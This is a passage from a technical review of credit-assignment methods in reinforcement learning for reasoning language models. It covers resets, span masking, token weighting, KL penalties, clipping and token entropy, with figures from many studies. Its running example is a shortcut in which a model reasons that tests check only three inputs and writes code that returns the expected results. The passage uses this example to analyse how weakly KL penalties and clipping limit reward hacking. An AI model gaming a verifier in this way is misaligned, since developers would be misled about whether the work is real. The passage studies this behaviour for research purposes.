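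Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, resample from only one point per question. At each training step, the model writes four ordinary responses, then four new continuations from a point within a failed response. The trainer compares the four continuations, as in GRPO, and applies the update only to the new text. One version, RRPO, picks the point at random. In the other, SRPO, the model reads the failed response and names the first wrong thought, and the continuations start just before it.

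The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Random resets did about as well as GRPO. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. On programming problems, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO.

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Results vary widely between the three runs of each method. On physics questions, for example, the Qwen model scored 45.5 ± 11.8 with SRPO and 39.8 ± 13.0 with random resets. On the olympiad benchmark, which matches the training data, SRPO scored slightly lower than random resets for both models. SRPO also depends on whether the model finds its own mistake. According to Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the model went back far enough about half the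 time. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, against 16.3% of the other cases.

If the reset lands just before the choice whether to write the sentence about empty input, all four continuations share the same prefix and GRPO's comparison is exact. But if the sentence has a probability of 0.2, there is a 41% chance that none of the four contains it, and then the group does not reinforce it. A reset that lands after the sentence does not reinforce it either, because the trainer does not train on the shared prefix. Resets start only from failed responses, so they would not retest a shortcut that passed, and the ordinary responses in the batch would continue to reinforce it.

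### Masking a span and measuring the answer

Masking is cheaper than resampling because the model doesn't have to write anything new. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a span of the reasoning, such as a calculation or a sentence, with placeholder tokens and measure how much less likely the model then finds the answer it gave:

$$I(s) = \log P(a \mid \text{reasoning}) - \log P(a \mid \text{reasoning without } s)$$

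They do this for up to ten spans per response and convert the results to weights between 0.5 and 4, which multiply the advantage of the tokens in each span. They trained three models on GSM8K with DAPO's loss and compared these weights with uniform, random and inverted ones. Accuracy on the test set was:

| Model | Weights from masking | Uniform | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
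| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gain over uniform weights was 0.8 to 1.1 points and was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. Inverting the weights did the most harm, which suggests that the scores contain some information about which spans matter. Masking made training 32% to 74% slower. It did not improve results on programming problems. Khandoga and colleagues think this is because a program is correct only if many parts are right, so no single span matters much, and because their software looked for arithmetic.

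Masking measures only what the answer depends on directly, given the rest of the text. Khandoga and colleagues found that chains of calculations were eleven times as common in the most important spans as in the least important ones, while sentences that set up an equation were rarer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by resampling, comparing the model's final answers when it writes that sentence with its answers when it writes something different in its place. By this measure, sentences that plan or backtrack mattered more than calculations.

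The two results are consistent if a plan affects the answer through the text that follows it. Once the model has written the calculations, it can state the answer without the plan. For example, suppose the model writes "The tests will probably check empty input" and then writes the code for empty input. Masking the sentence would barely change the probability of the final program, so the sentence would get a low weight even though it caused the model to write that code. Resampling would detect its effect.

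Masking scores are also computed without checking whether the answer is right. Khandoga and colleagues found almost the same average importance in correct and incorrect responses. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that such scores describe how the model reached its answer, not what earned the reward. They found that the scores from leaving out a segment correlated strongly with the size of the gradient, so they argue that weighting by these scores is redundant. The damage from inverting the weights is some evidence that the weighting is not completely redundant.

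*RREDCoT* instead uses a reference solution. After each segment, it measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer and the reference solution, and it credits the segment with the increase. Of the methods compared, its credit agreed best with the values from resampling. Qwen3-4B trained with RREDCoT scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, versus 85.0% with GRPO, but it scored 58.3% on AIME 2025, versus 60.0% with GRPO. Training also needed 1.5 to 2 times the compute. On a programming task, the thought about returning only three results would probably make the reference solution less likely, so it could lose credit even though it raises the chance of passing. Methods that measure that chance with the grader, such as VinePPO, would credit it on average.

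Li and colleagues score each token by masking it and measuring how far the whole distribution over answers shifts. Their method gained about two points over GRPO. They also estimated the same effect with one backward pass, which takes less compute and kept most of the gain. With this version, Qwen2.5-7B averaged only half a point less than with masking. To check the scores, they replaced tokens with the model's second choice and let the model finish the response. They found more of the tokens that changed the result by using these scores than by ranking tokens by the model's uncertainty.

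### How token weights can create a bias

These methods multiply GRPO's advantage by a weight that depends on the text the model wrote. Random weights do not favour any sentence, but weights that differ between two continuations can. If the sentence has weight *w*₁ and the alternative *w*₀, the average push on the sentence is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(w_1\,\bar A_1 - w_0\,\bar A_0\big)$$

where the two *Ā* are the average advantages with and without the sentence. For a neutral sentence they are equal, but under GRPO they are usually not zero, because the baseline is the average of the whole group and not the chance of success at that prefix.

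Suppose an attempt has a 0.9 chance of success in a group that passes half the time. Both average advantages are then +0.4, before the division by the standard deviation. If a neutral remark about the grader has weight 0.5 and the calculation the model might write instead has weight 2, the push on the remark is 0.16 × 0.4 × (0.5 − 2), or −0.096. That is six times as large as the push on the useful sentence under plain REINFORCE. On an attempt with a 0.1 chance of success, the push on the remark is +0.096.

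As with length normalization, the two effects cancel only if the model writes the remark equally often on both kinds of path. An accurate critic would remove the problem by bringing the average advantage at each prefix close to zero, but these methods are designed to avoid training a critic.

### Less weight for sensitive tokens

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, weight tokens by a different kind of sensitivity. They measure how much each token's probability changes when the prompt states that a verifier has judged the solution correct, or that it has judged it incorrect. Several earlier methods had used such changes to identify good tokens. If that worked, the two statements should change a token's probability in opposite directions.

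They mostly did not. In 400 responses from Qwen3 models, more than 80% of tokens hardly reacted to either statement. Among those that reacted clearly to both, over 91% shifted in the same direction for both. The most sensitive tokens were words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and mathematical operators barely changed. When the researchers used these shifts to decide whether to reinforce or suppress the most sensitive tokens, training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the model repeated words like "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

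Their own method, CSCR, only uses the size of the change. A token whose log-probability shifts by *s*, the larger of its two shifts, gets the weight

$$w = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - e^{-\alpha(s-\lambda)}\right) \quad \text{if } s \ge \lambda, \qquad w = 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *λ* is a threshold, set at 0.05, and is unrelated to PPO's *λ*. With *α* = 10 and *γ* = 0.2, even the most sensitive token keeps at least 80% of its weight. The trainer then rescales the weights to average 1 in each response.

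They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step. The smaller model scored 43.6% on AIME 2025, against 36.7% with GRPO, and the larger one scored 68.3%, against 65.0%. The gains over GRPO averaged about 4.7 and 2.1 points across five benchmarks. Slightly increasing the weight of sensitive tokens also improved on GRPO, though by less than reducing it, so it is less clear that the gains come from removing undeserved credit from these tokens. Larger reductions, with *γ* at 0.5 or 1, made training collapse, probably because long reasoning needs words like "Therefore" to hold it together.

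Sentences about graders could be among the sensitive ones, because both statements begin by mentioning a verifier, which may make words like "checker" more or less likely. CSCR would then reduce these sentences' credit whether or not they help. With an accurate baseline, a weight of 0.8 on the useful sentence and 1 on the alternative would lower the useful sentence's average push from 0.016 to about 0.013. With GRPO's baseline, a neutral sentence would get a push of −0.013 on the promising path described above and +0.013 on the failing one. Both are nearly as large as the push the useful sentence gets for helping.

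### Credit between intermediate answers

A model often states an answer and then keeps thinking, and the grader can check each of these intermediate answers. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called DASH, which splits the response at each answer. DASH gives a segment positive credit if the answer at its end is right and negative credit if it is wrong, and it penalizes later tokens in a wrong segment more heavily. If the model reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, DASH reinforces the first part and discourages the second, whereas GRPO would discourage both.

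Nemotron-4B averaged 59.5% on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with both DASH and Dr. GRPO, against 58.1% with Dr. GRPO alone and 57.0% with GRPO. Adding DASH to plain GRPO gained 0.5 points on this model, 1.5 on OLMo-3 and 4.1 on Phi-4. But DASH also gives partial credit to responses that contained the right answer at some point. Without this partial credit, the version based on GRPO averaged 54.6%, below plain GRPO, so splitting the credit did not help by itself in this experiment.

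Suppose the model has the right answer, writes "Let me make sure the checker will accept this format", and then states the same answer again. The remark did not change the result, but DASH gives it positive credit because its segment ends in a right answer. Lee and colleagues expected that rewarding every confirmation would encourage overthinking, so they reduce the credit with each repetition, though never to zero. If the remark leads the model to switch to a wrong answer, DASH penalizes it directly, without needing hundreds of rollouts to separate its effect from that of the rest of the response.

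## KL penalties and clipped updates

In the updates described so far, a sentence with positive expected credit becomes more common until the model writes it almost every time. A neutral sentence that has become more common by chance may stay that way. Trainers use two methods to change this. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. Clipping limits how far training moves a token's probability before the model writes new responses.

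### The cost of leaving the reference model

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With the penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \text{prefix}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid \text{prefix}_t)}\Big]$$

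The penalty on each token is a coefficient *β* times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability in the reference model. If the probability of the sentence about empty input has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty for writing it is 0.69*β*. The combined probability of the other continuations has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, so writing one of them earns a bonus of 0.29*β*. The average penalty at this point is 0.4 × 0.69*β* − 0.6 × 0.29*β*, or about 0.10*β*, while the average pass rate has risen by 0.02.

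The penalty comes from reinforcement learning with human feedback, where a trained reward model scores the responses. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and that the penalty helps keep the responses close to such text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a language model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

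### Where a sentence comes to rest

For a choice between two continuations, the penalized objective has a maximum that we can calculate. Let *p* be the probability of the sentence, *p*₀ its probability in the reference model, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ the pass rates with and without it. The part of the objective that depends on the choice is

$$p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0-\beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

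Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;e^{(q_1-q_0)/\beta}$$

The left side is the odds of the sentence. At the resting point, these equal the reference odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in pass rates and on *β*. In the running example, the reference odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the difference is 0.1. With *β* = 1, the factor is 1.105 and the sentence's resting probability is 0.22. With *β* = 0.1, the factor is 2.72 and the probability is 0.40. With *β* = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, so the model writes the sentence almost every time.

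For a neutral sentence, the difference is zero and the factor is 1 for any *β* above zero, so the penalty pulls the sentence back to its reference rate if it has drifted up. It also pulls back a sentence that has stopped being useful. If the model learned to handle empty input without the reminder, plain REINFORCE would leave the reminder at its current rate, but the penalty would gradually remove it.

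The KL penalty for raising a sentence to a given probability is larger when the sentence is rarer in the reference model. The penalty for reaching 0.5 is 0.22*β* if the reference probability is 0.2, and 2.76*β*, about twelve times as much, if it is 0.001. The table compares the sentence about empty input with the shortcut "they can only be testing the three inputs in the description", which raised the pass rate from 10% to 60% in an earlier example.

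| β | Helpful sentence, 20% in the reference | Helpful sentence, 0.1% in the reference | Shortcut, 0.1% in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.11% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.27% | 13% |
| 0.04 | 75% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Shen and colleagues describe the penalty as the standard limit on reward hacking, where responses score highly without doing what the developer wanted. The table shows how weak that limit can be. Because the difference in pass rates is in the exponent, the penalty holds back small gains much more than large ones. With *β* = 0.04, a rare, honest reminder that raises the pass rate by 10 points stays rare, while an equally rare shortcut that raises it by 50 points becomes dominant.

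### Two assumptions behind the resting point

The formula assumes that the text after the sentence incurs the same KL penalty as the text after the alternatives. This is often false under PPO, which subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so the credit for a sentence also includes the penalties on later tokens. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the penalty for deciding what to do next, which is a single term, from the penalty for writing a passage, which has one term per token and so grows with length.

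Suppose the sentence starts a deliberation of 500 extra tokens and the model has moved away from the reference by an average of 0.01 per token. The deliberation then adds a penalty of 5*β*, which multiplies the odds by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. With *β* = 0.1, the resting probability falls from 0.40 to below 0.005. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise notes that PPO may keep responses from growing longer because it penalizes the total divergence over the response.

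The formula also keeps the pass rates fixed at 60% and 50%, although training changes the later text too. If the model could adopt any distribution over whole responses, the best one under the penalty would be

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With *β* = 0.1, every passing response would become about 22,000 times more likely relative to every failing one. The model would almost always pass, with or without the sentence, and the sentence would appear in 23% of its responses, the same rate as among the reference model's passing responses. A real network cannot reach this optimum, because it would have to know at every point which continuations lead to a pass. In training, though, the frequency at which the sentence settles still moves back towards the reference rate as the model gets better at succeeding without the sentence.

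### GRPO's version of the penalty

GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as

$$D_t=\rho_t-\log\rho_t-1,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid\text{prefix}_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\text{prefix}_t)}$$

This estimate is never negative, and its average equals the KL divergence. Its gradient is another matter, because the trainer treats the sampled tokens as fixed when it differentiates the formula. The penalty then adds *β*(*ρ*ₜ − 1) to a token's multiplier. A sentence that has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 gets −0.5*β* when the model writes it, and the alternatives, which have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, get +0.33*β*. The average push on the sentence's logit is *β*(*p*₀ − *p*), so the sentence comes to rest where

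$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{q_1-q_0}{\sigma}=\beta\,(p-p_0)$$

GRPO therefore penalizes a sentence only for its own tokens, not for what follows it. Its resting points also differ somewhat from those in the table. GRPO's penalty is stronger near certainty, because an alternative that has become much rarer than in the reference model gets a large upward push whenever the model writes it. With *β* = 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation, the sentence about empty input would rest at 0.92 instead of almost 1.

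DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04. If scores are pass-or-fail and the group is evenly split, dividing by the standard deviation doubles the effect of the pass rates, and the useful sentence would settle at a probability of about 0.85. A neutral sentence would still settle at 0.2, but the pull toward that value is weak. At a probability of 0.3, the neutral sentence's average push is −0.004 per rollout, compared with +0.032 for the useful sentence at 0.2. At a single point in the response, the pull adds up to twice the noise only after about 50,000 rollouts. With a coefficient of 0.001, that would take more than 80 million.

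### Which recipes keep the penalty

DeepSeek-AI used the smaller coefficient, 0.001, for R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way as R1-Zero. With that value, the useful sentence would settle above 99%. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. It explains that a model can move far from where it started over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The iterative version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath also updates the reference model, at the start of each iteration.

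A moving reference makes the penalty limit how fast the policy changes. With *β* = 1, the useful sentence would settle at 22% in the first period, and 22% would become its new reference rate. After ten periods it would reach 40%, the same as with a fixed reference and *β* = 0.1. A moving reference also stops the penalty from reversing earlier drift in a neutral sentence's rate. If the rate is 30% when the trainer replaces the reference, the penalty will then pull it towards 30%.

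Other developers dropped the penalty. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its initial distribution anyway. Liu and colleagues set *β* to zero in Dr. GRPO. They argue that a rule-based verifier, unlike a reward model, stays reliable when the text changes, and that leaving out the reference model saves memory and computation and may improve results.

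Their argument holds if the verifier accepts only correct work. But Shen and colleagues point out that models can also exploit rule-based verifiers, for example through gaps in the test cases. Code that just returns the three expected results passes a test suite with three cases, however likely or unlikely the text is under the reference model. A penalty would discourage such a shortcut if it was rare in the reference model, but with coefficients like DeepSeek-AI's the effect would be small.

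Recipes from 2026 also differ on whether to include the KL term. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a model on the game of Go, keeps it in its GRPO objective. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), on understanding micro-dramas, uses DAPO's objective without it. Liu, Yin and colleagues omit it from their own method and even from the formula they give for GRPO. Such formulas are only a rough guide to what the developers ran, since the code can differ, as it did with length normalization in PPO.

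### The penalty and readable reasoning

Because the reference model learned from human text, the penalty discourages strange wording. It could keep chains of thought readable, but none of the works in this section measured this. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) states that developers commonly add the penalty to stabilize results, preserve fluency and mitigate reward hacking. In one of its experiments, coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave nearly the same results as no penalty, and the researchers raised the coefficient to 10 to see a difference. These values depend on the reward scale, so they are not comparable with DeepSeek-AI's.

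The closest measurement is of a different method, an extra reward for using the right language. DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, but the model scored slightly lower in programming and about the same in mathematics.

A small KL penalty probably would not have had this effect. If a foreign word had a probability of 0.001 in the reference model and 0.1 after training, each use would incur a penalty of 4.6*β*. With *β* = 0.001, that is equivalent to losing less than half a percentage point of pass rate, and the penalty disappears once the trainer updates the reference. R1-Zero did mix languages, although the GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-R1* includes the penalty. A grader-directed sentence in ordinary English would be penalized even less than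 a foreign word, because most of its tokens are already likely in the reference model once the sentence has begun.

### Clipping

Clipping applies when a trainer makes several updates from the same responses. Write *r* for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. PPO and GRPO then maximize

$$\min\big(r\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

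where clip replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. The usual value of *ε* is 0.2. If the advantage is positive and the ratio has passed 1.2, the expression no longer changes with *r*, so the token gets no further push in that round. If the advantage is negative, the push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. A token that has moved against its advantage still gets its full push.

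If a response with the sentence about empty input passes, the update stops raising the sentence's probability once it reaches 0.24. If the response fails, the update stops lowering it at 0.16. These limits apply only to sampled tokens, so other responses can move the sentence's probability further. For example, if the model continues in some other way and fails, the update can lower that continuation's probability from 0.8 to 0.64, which would raise the sentence's probability to 0.36.

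In the next round, the model writes new responses and all the ratios start again at 1. If the sentence's probability rose by 20% in every round, it would go from 0.2 to above 0.9 in nine rounds. Clipping therefore sets no level at which the probability settles, and it does not pull the probability back down. It also treats a useful sentence the same as a neutral one whose probability rose by chance.

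How often clipping matters depends on how many updates the trainer makes per round of responses. The DeepSeekMath team made one update per round, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. The DAPO team and DeepSeek-AI, for its 32-billion-parameter model, collected 8,192 responses per round and split them into 16 batches. They used each response once, so only updates on other responses could change its tokens' probabilities before the trainer reached it. Clipping would then affect a grader-directed sentence mainly when similar sentences in earlier batches had already strengthened it. Once the sentence reaches the limit, the remaining batches add nothing, which limits the advantage of sentences that are useful in many tasks. This is probably rare, since clipping affected very few tokens in the random-reward experiments.

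The same relative limit restricts unlikely tokens more. In DAPO's example, the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit, 1.08, is above 1. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 to leave more room for unlikely tokens, but kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probabilities of such tokens to zero. Adding this change to a run that already filtered out overlong responses raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%.

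The change also affects neutral sentences that reach the limits. Under the old limits, one full rise and one full fall multiply a probability by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the sentence becomes rarer. Under DAPO's limits, the factor is 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.02, so it becomes slightly more common.

### One limit for the whole response

GSPO, a variant of GRPO with a single ratio per response, applies the limits to the geometric mean of the token ratios. Shen and colleagues explain that because the reward belongs to the whole response, the correction for changed probabilities should also apply to the whole response. Liu, Yin and colleagues add that the ratios of single tokens vary a lot, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different tokens. This variation can make training unstable.

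The true correction would be the product of all the ratios, so the geometric mean is also inexact. The product becomes extreme in long responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues limit the geometric mean to between 0.998 and 1.0025, but at the upper limit, the product for a 5,000-token response is more than 250,000.

With one ratio per response, a short sentence in a long response has almost no influence on when the push stops. If the probability of the first word of the sentence about empty input goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the ratio of a 5,000-token response is 1.00014. Per-token clipping would have stopped the push on that word at 0.24, or 0.256 with DAPO's limit, but here it continues until the response as a whole has changed enough, for example when every token has become 0.25% more likely. The push then stops for every token in the response, including any whose probability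 has not changed.

A single sentence has a larger effect in a short response. In a 500-token response, raising one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 is enough to reach the upper limit. So if a shortcut leads straight to a short program, a sharp rise in the probability of the thought that starts it can stop any further reinforcement of the whole response. In a 5,000-token response, the same rise would use only about a tenth of the allowed change.

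## Which tokens change: entropy and token-replacement experiments

Broadcast credit gives every token of a sentence the same multiplier, but training changes some of those tokens far more than others. Suppose a sentence about the tests has 20 tokens, and the model writes the first with probability 0.2 and each later one with probability 0.99, given the tokens before it. By the 1 − *p* rule, the update pushes the first token's logit by 0.8 times the advantage and each later token's by 0.01 times. The 19 later pushes add up to 0.19 times the advantage, so the first token gets about four fifths of the total.

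The probabilities change even more unevenly than the logits, because raising the logit of a near-certain token hardly raises its probability. If every choice had its own logit, the change in a token's log-probability would be proportional to (1 − *p*)², which is 0.64 for the first token and 0.0019 for the other nineteen combined. Training therefore mainly changes how often the model begins the sentence. The model now writes the exact sentence in 0.2 × 0.99¹⁹, or 17%, of rollouts. Making the later tokens certain would raise this to 20%, while making the first token certain would raise it to 83%.

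A real sentence may contain several such decisions. "The" can begin hundreds of sentences, so the model may not commit to thinking about the tests until the second word. Later, it may give "empty input" and "large input" a probability of 0.5 each. Whichever it chooses gets a push of 0.5, so the update strengthens that particular guess about the tests as well as the habit of guessing.

### Token entropy

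Researchers can find these points without reading the text, by computing the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every position:

$$H_t = -\sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{prefix}_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{prefix}_t)$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one continuation, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more of them. Two continuations with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give an entropy of 0.50. Splitting the 0.8 evenly among eight continuations raises it to 2.16.

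Wang, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University brought token entropy into the debate about credit in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). They had Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions, which means that one continuation had a probability above 99.8%. It was above 0.672 at only 20% of positions.

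Words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens. To test whether these tokens steer the reasoning, they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it at other tokens.

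### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but kept only the gradients of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Each of these tokens still got the advantage of its whole response, so the method selects tokens by how uncertain the model's prediction was, not by whether they helped. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

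| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% only | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 8B model on the lower-entropy 80% of tokens, its accuracy fell substantially. They conclude that high-entropy tokens produce nearly all the gains from outcome-based reinforcement learning.

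The arithmetic of the 20-token sentence helps explain why dropping the low-entropy tokens did no harm, since their direct updates would have been small anyway. It doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that updates on low-entropy tokens reduce exploration. In their runs, the model's overall entropy stayed higher when they trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

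The positions with the highest entropy also stayed mostly the same after training. Wang and colleagues took responses from a 14B model trained for 1,360 steps with ordinary DAPO and marked the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, once using the trained model's probabilities and once using the base model's. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%. So training mostly shifts the probabilities at positions where entropy was already high.

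### How much depends on the forks

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a control in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* by training Qwen3-8B on a random 20% of the tokens. The model scored 42.6%, compared with 43.6% when trained on all tokens, so training on a randomly chosen fifth of the tokens can nearly match training on all of them. Like the random weights in an earlier experiment, random selection doesn't change the direction of the average update.

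In a second experiment with more training data, Li, Wu and colleagues compared random tokens with high-entropy tokens. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.4% with all tokens, 33.7% with a random 20% and 34.4% with the 20% of highest entropy. The high-entropy run did better on MATH but fell from 5.8% to 1.8% on AIME. The equal averages for all tokens and high-entropy tokens agree with Wang and colleagues' result for the 8B model, where the gain was only half a point. The experiment doesn't show whether the gains on the 14B and 32B models would remain under the same control.

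Yang and colleagues, who studied logic puzzles, gave almost the opposite advice. They wanted to stop low-probability tokens, which tend to occur at high-entropy positions, from dominating the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the conflict to clipping, which mostly stops changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens when a batch is reused many times. Wang and colleagues made 16 updates per round of responses, while Yang and colleagues made 2.

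High entropy also doesn't guarantee that a choice matters. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that knowing the reward can't, on average, change the token probabilities much at a low-entropy position. Entropy is therefore an upper limit on how much information a token choice can carry about the reward. In the running example, the fork has an entropy of 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits, but the choice there carries only about 0.005 bits of information about whether the response passes.

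One reason for the gap is that models often give similar probability to different wordings. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a constructed case in which two connecting words are equally likely at the start of a thought, but the thought that follows is nearly fixed. For example, a model could be as likely to write "But" as "Wait", and write "the tests may include negative numbers" after either. The connecting word would then have high entropy but no expected credit, because the pass rate is the same after both.

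Entropy can also miss important choices. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 1% with the lowest probability. The high-entropy tokens were mostly line breaks and mathematical terms such as "sqrt", while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the low-probability tokens. *ARES* (2025) notes that words like "however" can appear at positions with very low entropy even when they mark a major turn in the reasoning.

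This matters most for rare sentences. Suppose the model writes the shortcut "they can only be testing the three inputs in the description" with probability 0.001 and otherwise almost always continues the same way. The entropy at that point is about 0.008, which would put it in the lower half of Wang and colleagues' distribution. When the model samples the shortcut, ordinary training gives its first token a push of 0.999 times the advantage, nearly the maximum. Training on only the highest-entropy tokens would remove that push.

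Even so, high-entropy tokens matter more on average. *EP-GRPO* (2026) randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each response from a trained model. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens lowered accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Another way to find the tokens that matter is to let a base model write and use the trained model's choices only at certain points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

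RL-replace computes the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at every step. If both models have the same most likely token, the base model samples the next token. Otherwise, the procedure uses the trained model's most likely token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. On the easier MATH-500 problems, RL-replace recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models.

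The effect extended well beyond the replaced tokens. RL-replace responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Each replaced token becomes part of the prefix, so it can change everything the base model writes afterwards.

Every RL-replace response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing only this first word on the base model raised accuracy to 13.2%, accounting for 35% of the RL-replace gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. The 35% figure is rough because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and repeated runs of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

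Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a simple rule could replace those later choices. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so they tried to insert such words automatically:

- Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model wrote a section heading directly after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.5%.
- Forcing "Re", a prefix that the trained model also favours, lowered it to 4.3%.
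- Raising the probability of "Re" without forcing it gave about 8.5%, within the normal variation of the base model.
- Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening left only 0.26%.

The timing of these words evidently matters. In one successful response, the trained model wrote "Wait" after a sum, which led it to check for double counting, whereas a rule inserts the word whether or not there is anything to check. Reflective words were also a small part of what RL-replace changed. The researchers classified 9,099 replacements in successful responses to problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.1% were opening or pause words.

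The remaining benefit depended on the trained model's specific tokens. When the researchers forced the "Alright" opening and used the base model's most likely token at the disagreement points, accuracy was 14.7%. It was 18.4% with the trained model's tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, also found sparse changes when comparing the full next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training. The probabilities were nearly unchanged at over 98% of positions in a model trained with GRPO and over 83% in one trained with DAPO. The changes were largest near the start of a response. Replacing about 38 tokens per response with the GRPO model's choices raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, and putting about 29 base-model tokens into the GRPO model's responses undid the gain. DAPO training also changed probabilities at positions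 where the base model had been confident, which is further evidence that entropy doesn't identify every position that training changes.

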